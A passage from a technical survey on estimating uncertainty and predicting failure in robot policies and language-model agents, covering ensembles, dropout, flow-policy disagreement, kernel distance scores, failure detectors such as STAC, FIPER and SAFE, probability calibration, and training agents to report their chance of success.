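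In a second experiment, with a robot arm, the variance was also high at the start of movements towards familiar targets, and it dropped once the arm was moving. Rana and colleagues attribute this to the many paths the arm can take at the start. A policy trained by trial and error needs to find only one good path, so separately trained policies can settle on different ones. They then disagree because several paths work, and more training would not necessarily remove the disagreement.

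Comparing critics, the networks that estimate an action's future reward, avoids part of this problem because every critic evaluates the same action. In *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) train all critics towards the same target, so the critics come to agree on situations that are common in training but can still differ on new ones. Each critic also outputs a range of possible rewards, which captures aleatoric uncertainty separately. During training, the system seeks out actions on which the critics disagree, to learn about them. Kanazawa et al. write that unexpectedly high disagreement after deployment "should raise a warning". Their experiments, which include controlling a simulated power grid, test whether the method speeds up learning but not how well the warnings work.

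### Dropout as a cheaper ensemble

An ensemble of five policies takes five times as much training as one policy, but Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and treat the outputs as if they came from different members of an ensemble.

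This saves training time, but every estimate still takes many passes through the network. The spread also depends on how the prediction is split among the values that the network adds together. Suppose the last layer adds four values of 1.25 to get 5 degrees. Dropout removes each value with probability one half and doubles the ones that remain, so the variance of the sum is $4 \times 1.25^2 = 6.25$. If the layer instead adds 100 values of 0.05, the variance is $100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$, although the prediction and the training data are the same. Choi and colleagues used this method in their synthetic test, in which the uncertainty hardly rose where they had removed the data.

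### Mutual information for discrete actions

Some policies choose among actions that have no distance between them, such as the next tool for a software agent to call. Mutual information then takes the place of the variance between members. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, define it as total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part. For $M$ members with action probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

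$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, here in bits. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members. With two members and two possible actions, left and right, three cases show the difference:

| Probability of left (member 1, member 2) | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
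|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90%, 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total entropy is the same. In the first row, both members have learned that drivers go either way. In the last row, the members are certain of opposite actions, so at least one of them is wrong about the junction.

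With an ensemble of $M$ members, mutual information cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, or 1 bit for two members. Like entropy, it does not depend on the distance between actions, so the variance of the members' means is more useful for steering.

### Comparing policies that generate actions from noise

Flow policies do not output the probabilities this formula needs. Many are vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn images and an instruction into movements and are built on a pretrained vision and language model. Comparing one sampled action from each of two policies would be misleading, because even if the policies are identical, one can sample −10 degrees at the obstacle and the other +10 degrees.

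Römer and colleagues instead compare the directions in which two policies move the same half-finished action. They start the first policy from random noise and let it generate an action in ten steps. At each step they also compute the direction that the second policy would take from the same point. Two identical policies then differ by exactly zero. The method, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), rests on an identity that they prove for idealised flows:

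$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{t}{1-t}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u^1_t(a_t, o) - u^2_t(a_t, o) \rVert^2 \, dt .$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. On the right, $u^1_t$ and $u^2_t$ are the two directions at time $t$, and the average runs over the first policy's unfinished actions $a_t$. The weight $t/(1-t)$ is 0.11 at $t = 0.1$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$, so differences between the directions count most near the end.

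If both policies produce Gaussians with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same variance $v$, the integral equals $(m_1 - m_2)^2 / 2v$. A gap of 8 degrees between the policies gives a score of 32 on a road where the standard deviation among drivers is 1 degree, but only 0.32 where it is 10 degrees. This scaling is sensible because 8 degrees is a small difference where drivers themselves differ by more. The average divergence over all pairs is an upper bound on the mutual information, but the bound can be very loose. With two policies, the mutual information is at most 0.69 in the same units, even when the score is 32. An engineer can use the score to rank situations but should not read it as an amount of information.

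Pretraining a vision-language-action model twice would be very expensive, so Römer and colleagues take one pretrained policy and fine-tune it twice on the same data, in a different order each time. In their tests on a real robot, the score computed from these two policies detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 73%, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Computing each action took 1.53 times as long as it did without the score. Using four policies raised balanced accuracy to 78% but took 2.48 times as long. Replacing the second policy with a copy of the first that has random noise added to its weights gave 68% and took 1.17 times as long.

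### When the members agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals missing knowledge only if the members make different predictions where they lack that knowledge. Suppose all three steering policies have learned from dry roads that the brightest edge marks the lane. In snow, they may all follow the snowbank and predict 8.9, 9 and 9.1 degrees when the correct angle is 0. The disagreement is 0.007, as low as on the familiar bend. Adding members would not help, because they would learn the same rule from the same recordings. Policies fine-tuned from one pretrained model share even more, including any errors from pretraining.

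*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which ensemble members often converged to similar functions, and findings that the spread of such methods can follow noise in the data more closely than the amount of data. For example, if each member estimates the average steering angle on a bend from its own 100 recordings, the variance of its estimate is the variance among drivers divided by 100. This gives 0.04 on a bend where drivers' steering angles have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and 1 where the standard deviation is 10 degrees. The second bend scores 25 times as high, although both have the same amount of data. More recordings would reduce both values, so they do measure epistemic uncertainty. But a warning system that uses this score may rank a well-recorded bend where drivers steer differently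 as more uncertain than a poorly recorded one where they steer alike.

### Measuring distance from the demonstrations

Keller and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving out the predicted actions and measuring how far an observation lies from the demonstrations. They use the policy's embedding of the observation, a list of numbers that it computes from the images, the instruction and the position of the robot. The similarity between two embeddings $z$ and $z'$ is

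$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 over a distance set by $\ell$. The uncertainty score is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z, Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\, k(Z, z) .$$

Here $Z$ is the set of demonstration embeddings, $k(z, Z)$ lists the similarity of the new observation to each of them, $K$ contains their similarities to one another, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The matrix inverse keeps ten nearly identical demonstrations from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. This formula is the variance of a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs.

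With a single demonstration and $\lambda = 0.01$, the score reduces to $1 - k^2/1.01$. It is 0.01 at the demonstration, 0.64 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. Farther away it stays close to 1, so it barely differs between a strange scene and a very strange one.

The formula uses no recorded actions, so a fork with many recordings gets a low score even if drivers steer differently there. Fitting needs no training. Keller and colleagues run the demonstration observations through the finished policy once, rescale the embeddings so that no direction dominates the distances, and factorise the matrix $K + \lambda I$. Fitting takes well under a second on a graphics processor with about 1,500 observations. They call the result a kernel-variance head and test two versions. KV-CTX uses the output of the vision and language part of the policy, and KV-DEC uses the last layer of the part that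 generates movements, at the ninth of ten steps.

The method depends on the embeddings separating unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. If a steering network has learned to ignore road texture because it never mattered in training, a snowy road could have an embedding close to that of a dry one and get a low score. Keller and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do nothing during training to prevent it.

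### One policy against two

The comparison between the heads and VFD used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. Each policy had first learned from 1,437 demonstrations, which covered 30 other tasks and only three of these ten. It then received further demonstrations in rounds of five. The policies were compared before the first round and after the tenth, each trained with three random seeds.

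One test measures how closely the policy's average uncertainty on each task correlates with its failure rate on that task. Another refers the starting situations with the highest uncertainty to a stronger policy, which stands in for a human helper and succeeds about 80% of the time. This second test's score, the referral gain, is 0 if choosing by uncertainty does no better than choosing at random and 1 if it matches the best choice in hindsight.

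| Score | Policies needed | Correlation with task failure | Referral gain across tasks | Referral gain within a task | GPU-minutes to score 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 |
| Entropy of one policy's actions | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 | not reported |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | none | 0.82 | 0.52 | none possible | not applicable |

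The single-policy heads match the two-policy ensemble with much less computation. KV-CTX scored situations about 50 times as fast as VFD and avoided about four GPU-hours of initial training for a second policy. Choosing each round's new demonstrations by KV-CTX raised the policy's success rate to 65.7%, compared with 61.9% for VFD and 54.7% for random choice. With only three seeds, the difference between KV-CTX and VFD may be due to chance.

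The factor of 50 probably overstates the gap for a robot that is already moving. VFD took 38.8 minutes for 500 situations, or nearly five seconds each. Römer and colleagues report that their two-policy version adds only 89 milliseconds to each action on a real robot. These figures are not directly comparable because the hardware and settings differ, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from how each group ran the method.

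The entropy of a single policy's actions cannot represent missing knowledge, but before the first round it had a correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations, because sampled actions happened to spread more widely on the seven tasks without any. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation had fallen to 0.21, while VFD still reached 0.82. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a different single-policy signal, the curvature of the path from noise to action. This adds almost no computation, since the policy computes the path anyway. But a path that first heads between two safe routes and then turns towards one of them is also curved, so a high value may still reflect a choice between safe routes rather than missing knowledge.

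### Telling tasks apart

The last row of the table weakens the case for all of these scores. Counting the demonstrations for each task uses neither the images nor the policy, yet it did at least as well as every learned score in both tests across tasks. Before the first round, the policy failed almost every time on the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70–88% of attempts on the other three, so a score could do very well just by recognising which tasks were new. Recognising new tasks is useful in deployment, where nobody has counted the demonstrations for a new task, but it is much easier than predicting which attempts at a known task will fail.

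After ten rounds, the scores predicted failure within a task little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX and 0.55 for VFD. This is partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, and a score computed before the run starts can't predict that variation. The scores would have given almost no help to someone supervising a robot that repeats one task.

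Keller and colleagues then created larger differences within each task by changing the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the robot's wrist camera. For this test, they trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks. The AUROC for failure rose to 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD. The referral gain within a task rose to 0.46, 0.40 and 0.40, respectively. The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of changes, so the referral gains may not carry over to a helper who has never seen the problem.

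A separate head for each input can also show the operator which input is unfamiliar. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 centimetres, KV-CTX detected the error no better than chance and VFD reached an AUROC of only 0.62, but a head that read only the robot's state detected it perfectly. The separate heads stayed at chance when the instruction came from another task and named objects missing from the scene, because each input was familiar by itself. KV-DEC, which reads the combination, detected this mismatch every time.

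### Unfamiliar situations that go well

A perfect measure of unfamiliarity would still give false alarms, because policies often succeed in situations they have not seen. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more (correlation between 0.75 and 0.79). But among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the rate by about 40 points. A single threshold on KV-DEC's score would therefore flag some fairly harmless changes and miss some harmful ones.

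Referral to a stronger policy does not always help, either. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally, so referral gained little. When the target object was partly hidden, the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the one it was meant to help.

Römer and colleagues argue that disagreement handles harmless novelty better than distance does. They placed unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background of real tasks, and also tested in simulation. Across these tests, VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. This is plausible because two policies can both ignore a piece of fruit and agree on how to move, even though the image is new. However, VFD probably missed more failures than the better of the two detectors. If the reported averages cover the same runs, VFD flagged about 63% of failures and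 that detector about 70%.

It is unclear whether kernel-variance heads share the weakness of those detectors. They also measure unfamiliarity, but KV-DEC takes its input from a layer close to the final movement, where the fruit may no longer make much difference. Its slightly higher AUROC for failure under changed inputs is some evidence for this. However, Keller and colleagues computed those scores before the robot moved and did not test whether a rising score during a run warns of failure.

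## Predicting failure in robots that generate sequences of actions

Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models usually generate a block of future movements, which most papers call an action chunk. They carry out the first part of the chunk, then take a new observation and generate another. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used robots that generated 16-step chunks and usually replanned after 4 steps, so the last 12 steps of each chunk overlapped with the first 12 of the next.

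These blocks complicate monitoring because very different blocks may all be right, and it takes many samples to tell whether the policy is confused or has several good options. *SAFE* (2025) reports that for the large vision-language-action models $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, generating 10 blocks took 1.52 and 2.21 times as long, respectively, as generating one. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a delay can itself disturb the robot's movements and bring it into unfamiliar situations. But unlike a single action, a block also contains a forecast of what the policy will do next, which a monitor can check a moment later.

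### Checking whether the plan keeps changing

Agia and colleagues' method, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), samples a batch of blocks each time the robot replans. It then compares the distribution of the overlapping steps with the distribution from the previous batch. Single blocks would not be enough, because two samples from the same distribution can pass an obstacle on different sides. One of STAC's distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy,

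$$D = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a$ and $a'$ come from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ come from the new one, and $k$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical movements and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose that $k$ is 1 for two blocks on the same side of the obstacle and 0 for blocks on opposite sides:

| Old batch | New batch | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
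| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

A policy that keeps switching sides gets the highest score, but one that settles on a side also gets a positive score. In practice, Römer and colleagues observed that STAC typically rose when a policy committed to one of several options.

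STAC adds up $D$ from the start of the run and warns when the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is fitted only to successful runs, so STAC needs no examples of failure. In the main simulated test, two mobile arms had to close a box, which sometimes had unfamiliar dimensions. STAC caught 99% of failures and gave no warning in 94% of successful runs. Three detectors of unfamiliar images flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. On a real robot that had to push a chair up to a table, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, on average 9.8 seconds into the run, and gave one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

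A policy can stick to one plan and still fail, either by confidently putting an object in the wrong place or by stalling. In simulated tests where most failures were of this sort, STAC caught only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. Together the two monitors caught 93%, but raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the models they used, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to knock something over. Agia and colleagues describe their aim as detecting failures as they occur, not predicting them.

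Seligmann and colleagues check consistency with a single block per replanning. They take the average gap between the old and new plans for the position of the gripper and divide it by the range of movement that the new plan covers. A gap of 1 centimetre therefore counts as 0.5 in a precise movement of 2 centimetres, but only 0.05 in a sweep of 20 centimetres. The result $\hat c_t$ then enters a running average,

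$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat c_t .$$

One abrupt change of plan with $\hat c_t = 2$ raises a score of zero to 0.2, while ten in a row raise it to 1.3. The smoothing therefore helps distinguish a harmless switch of route, which happens once, from confusion, which persists. STAC uses many samples to make this distinction. The smoothing also delays the warning.

Their full monitor, VLA-FAIL, adds a second score for the confident mistakes that consistency misses. Like the kernel-variance heads, it measures how far the policy's internal features lie from those in the training data. The monitor warns if either score crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks, without failures for training, and reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. These are three of the results for $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$:

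| Task | Consistency | Feature distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combination was the best of the three only on the cups task, but it does not require the engineer to know in advance how the robot will fail. STAC's results on the same tasks varied widely. With another policy, X-VLA, it reached 0.98 on the cups task but 0.18 on the drawer task. Seligmann and colleagues gave STAC 32 samples per step, while Agia and colleagues used 256 for tasks with many valid routes, which may explain part of the variation.

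### Warning only when two signs agree

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, measures how scattered the sampled blocks are at a single moment. It uses entropy because variance gives the wrong ranking when there are several valid routes. The earlier safe choice between routes at −10 and +10 degrees has a variance of 101, while a confused policy that samples every angle between them equally often has a variance of only 33. With quarter-degree bins, the entropy is 3.5 for the safe choice and 4.4 for the confused policy, which is the right order. FIPER calculates the entropy separately for each future step and each direction of movement, because estimating it for the whole block at once would take far too many samples.

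A second score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. A small network with fixed random weights converts the policy's features into a list of numbers, and another network is trained on successful runs to reproduce that list. The second network has not been trained on unfamiliar features, so its error on them is larger. FIPER sums each score over the most recent steps and warns only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

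The test covered three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair), with a separate policy for each. Calibration used only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length, and flagged 35% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy on the real tasks was 85% for the rope and 96% for the chair. A variant that warned when either score was high caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

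A false alarm rate of 35% would be a serious problem for a fairly reliable robot. If the robot failed in one run out of ten, and these rates carried over, only 22% of warnings would be correct. A stricter type of threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but it missed 28% of failures and its warnings came later, at 47% of the maximum run length.

FIPER warns only when both of its scores are high, while VLA-FAIL warns when either one is, so the two methods have different weaknesses. When a robot confidently reaches for the wrong object in an unfamiliar kitchen, the entropy of its actions may be low, in which case FIPER gives no warning, however strange the kitchen looks. VLA-FAIL would give a warning, but it would also give one in a strange kitchen where the robot is doing fine.

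### Disturbing the policy's weights

Velocity-field disagreement needs a second fine-tuned policy to estimate what the first has not learned. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the extra training by adding small random changes to selected weight matrices:

$$W_k = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\, A_k B_k^\top .$$

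Here $d$ is the input size of the matrix, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change, and $A_k$ and $B_k$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, which take much less memory than a full matrix. Lee and Har run the original policy and four altered copies from the same starting noise, and use the variance of their actions as the score, though only the original controls the robot. If the training data firmly determine the right action, small changes to the weights should barely change the policy's output.

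They tested the method in simulation on LIBERO-PRO, a set of household tasks with changes such as moved objects or different scenery. It needed successful runs to set the threshold but no failures. In the groups of tasks with moved objects, it ranked failures better than the variance of five sampled blocks did:

| Group of tasks | Policy's success rate | AUROC, altered weights | AUROC, sampled blocks |
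|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 44% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Goal | 33% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Object | 21% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Altering the weights produced warnings 10% later than sampling did in the spatial group and 41% later in the goal group. Lee and Har describe the method only as competitive on a real robot with an unfamiliar object.

The object group is the most informative because the policy failed most often there and every score did poorly. FIPER's entropy reached only 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Lee and Har cite findings that these models sometimes repeat memorised movements regardless of the instruction. If the robot reaches smoothly for the place where the object used to be, its sampled blocks will be similar, and small changes to the policy's weights may not alter the movement.

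### Failed runs usually last longer

Many simulators stop a run when the robot succeeds but let a failing run continue until the time limit. Any score that adds up over time then rises higher in failed runs, even if nothing unusual happens in them. Suppose every step adds 1 to the score, successful runs take 60 steps, and the limit is 100. A threshold of 80 separates failed runs from successful ones perfectly, but the score only measures elapsed time, and the warning comes after every successful run would have ended.

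Römer and colleagues found that summing scores over the whole run worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer, but gave very late warnings. They concluded that such scores detect failed runs mainly by their length. STAC sums its score in this way, so run length may have contributed to the accuracy that Agia and colleagues report. Run length probably does not explain all of that accuracy, because they also show that the score grows faster in failed runs.

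*SAFE* deals with this problem by comparing all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one when it calculates AUROC on LIBERO, the original household benchmark on which LIBERO-PRO builds. In its real-robot experiments, every run lasted a fixed time, whether or not the robot had succeeded.

### Training a detector on failures

*SAFE* trains a small network to detect failure from the features in the last layer of the policy. Training requires recordings of both successful and failed runs, each labelled only with its outcome. One version turns the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up to get a score. Its loss is linear in each number, which pushes the number to 1 for features that occur mostly in failed runs and to 0 for the rest. The score is therefore roughly the number of steps with features that indicate failure. A second version uses a recurrent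 network, which retains information from earlier steps. Each version takes less than a millisecond per decision.

If a robot picks up a carrot correctly but drops it at step 70 of 100, *SAFE* labels all 100 steps as failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this mislabels the good grasp. They also use one label per run, but their training requires only that the most suspicious step of a failed run score higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one. The training then treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. This improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the strongest earlier classifier, and the warnings came close to the moments people had marked as the start of failure.

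Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They train on the steps before a failure, such as dropping a carrot, and discard those after it, because a detector that learns to recognize a fallen carrot can't warn of the drop in advance. This requires someone to mark the time of each failure, and they release 3,180 annotated runs. On tasks absent from training, their probe, VLA-TuG, improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. It also identifies the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which could help an operator decide what to do.

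The two groups disagree partly because they want different things from a detector. If half of all runs that start with a certain grasp end in failure, a detector trained on final outcomes should learn to output 50% at that grasp, which is the correct chance of failure even though nothing has gone wrong yet. But final outcomes are a poor guide to when the failure begins. An operator who has time to prevent a failure needs to know how likely it is, while one who only has to stop the robot after a mistake can rely on an estimate of when the failure begins.

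Whether a warning counts as early also depends on when annotators mark the failure. *SAFE* compares its warnings with failure times that annotators picked from video, and many warnings came before those times. But the annotators marked a stuck robot only after a few seconds and a missed grasp only after several attempts, so part of the lead time comes from their delay in marking failures. With $\pi_0$-FAST in simulation, *SAFE* predicted 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector had probably recognised a difficult task or starting position. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected early only if the warning comes no later than the marked time.

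### With and without recorded failures

*SAFE* also compares its detector with several alternatives on the same runs. The real robot, a single arm running $\pi_0$-FAST, performed 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Each split used three of the tasks as new ones. The table gives the AUROC, using the summing version of *SAFE*. Some of these policies output actions in discrete pieces called tokens, each with a probability.

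| Score | Uses failures | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, known tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | No | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Variance of 10 sampled blocks | No | 0.71 | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| Consistency, one block at a time | No | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Distance from past successes minus distance from past failures | Yes | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
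| *SAFE* | Yes | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The simulation averages are not strictly comparable because not every score applies to every policy, but recorded failures clearly helped on tasks that the detector had already seen. The gain was smaller on new tasks, and the AUROC of 0.64 on the real robot is too low for an operator to rely on. *SAFE*'s lead over the simple distance score on the real robot may also be due to chance, since both results varied by about 0.05 between splits. In simulation, the variance and consistency scores did as well on new tasks as on known ones, presumably because they do not learn what failure looks like on particular tasks.

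Consistency did worse than chance at predicting failure on the real robot, possibly because the robot froze in some failed runs, and a frozen robot can keep the same plan indefinitely. Seligmann and colleagues got much better results from consistency on real robots, but they fine-tuned their policies for the tasks and smoothed the score heavily.

A detector trained on failures can also learn to catch mistakes the robot makes while moving smoothly and confidently, if the recordings contain them. But the real-robot test required 390 failed runs, which is feasible when the robot is handling carrots and cups but not when a failure could injure someone. An engineer without such recordings can start with a consistency score and a feature distance, save the failures that occur under supervision, and train a detector once there are enough. For a robot that will mostly receive new tasks, the recordings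 would need to cover many different tasks, because more failures on the same few tasks would probably add little.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Estimating risk requires a probability of failure. The recurrent version of *SAFE* outputs a number between 0 and 1, but this is not that probability, because training gives failed and successful runs equal total weight. In simulation, $\pi_0$ fails in about 15% of runs, so a situation with a 15% chance of failure would get a score of about 0.5.

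Platt scaling corrects such distortions by fitting a curve with two parameters to runs whose outcomes are known:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha z + \beta)}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the score. In this example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \log(0.15/0.85) = -1.73$ turn a score of 0.5 into a probability of 0.15. Fitting two parameters takes much less data than training a detector, but the data must still include failures.

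Platt scaling with a positive $\alpha$ leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot make an uninformative score useful for predicting failure. In the *SAFE* tests, the average token probability of the OpenVLA policy had an AUROC of 0.44 on known tasks and 0.52 on new ones, where 0.5 is chance level. Recalibrating this score would give every run nearly the same failure probability, close to the average failure rate.

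Prompt ensembles average a policy's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, which can change how its actions rank by confidence. Zollo and Zemel use them with Platt scaling to calibrate vision-language-action models. If the confidence is 0.9 for one wording but 0.5 and 0.4 for two others, the average falls to 0.6, reflecting the policy's sensitivity to phrasing. Each extra wording requires another pass through the model. A robot that ignores its instructions would be equally confident whatever the wording, so this method would miss the memorised movements that Lee and Har describe. The method also needs a policy that outputs probabilities, and $\pi_0$ does not output them.

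A different approach learns how the probability should change during a run. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues (2026) apply temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning, to the calibration of vision-language-action models. The technique relies on the fact that the chance of failure now must equal the average chance of failure one step later. Instead of training every step towards the final outcome, it moves each prediction $p_t$ towards the next one,

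$$p_t \leftarrow p_t + \eta\,(p_{t+1} - p_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Only the last prediction moves towards the actual outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose that 100 recorded runs pass through a loose grasp and 60 of them fail. Only two of the runs start from a particular unusual position, and both succeed. Training on final outcomes therefore gives that position a 0% chance of failure. Temporal-difference learning gives it 60%, because both runs lead to a loose grasp, and 60% of runs with a loose grasp fail. Temporal-difference learning makes better use of scarce failures, but it depends on features that distinguish situations with different risks. If the features cannot distinguish a loose grasp on a sponge from one on a wet glass, the model predicts the same average risk for both, and the error spreads back to every earlier step that leads to either.

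## Training language-model agents to state their chance of success

An engineer can ask a language-model agent how likely it is to succeed. Such an agent works through a task in steps, such as searching a website or editing a file, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Most models will state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 with every action if instructed to. This adds only a line of output and needs no access to the model's internals.

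Without special training, agents usually overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made by reviewing the finished work, even though the review had more information. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of solving a command-line task from its description alone. On the harder of two test sets, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 15 percentage points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 41. All the models gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell further.

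### Signals at each step

Two other signals come from the action distribution. A language model writes its action one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the engineer can multiply the probabilities of the chosen tokens or average the entropy across the steps. This takes almost no extra computation. But token entropy treats different wordings as different answers. In an example from Lin and colleagues, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but divide the probability between them.

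Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. The engineer samples the action ten times and counts how many samples mean the same thing. For agents, however, whether two actions mean the same thing depends on their consequences. Two differently worded searches may return the same page, and two delete commands that differ by one character may remove different files. Sampling whole tasks instead of single actions would capture the consequences, but it would be slow, and an agent can't repeat actions such as sending an email just to compare the results.

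Both signals describe the next action, and an agent can be sure of a sensible next action even after it has ruined the task.

### From one step to the whole task

It is tempting to multiply the confidence in each step to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show with a coin why this fails even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a hidden coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. In general, for two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes,

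$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)} .$$

In real agents, success at different steps is usually positively correlated, because a mistake such as misreading a date spoils several later steps. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of this correlation in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs got through those steps without an error. Overstated confidence adds an error in the opposite direction. If an agent states 95% for steps that succeed 85% of the time, the product over four steps is 81%, while the product of the true rates is 52%.

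An agent can also recover from a wrong step, and many tasks have several right next steps, so it is often unclear what a "correct" step is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore trains the agent to predict the outcome of the whole task, rather than the correctness of each step, from everything that has happened so far.

### A reward that peaks at the true probability

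Hathidara's agent writes an action and then a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 that the current attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, its outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every step of the attempt earns a reward that includes

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 .$$

If the true probability of success at that step is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[1-c^2\bigr] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 .$$

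Only the last term depends on $c$, and it vanishes when $c = p$. With $p = 0.7$, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
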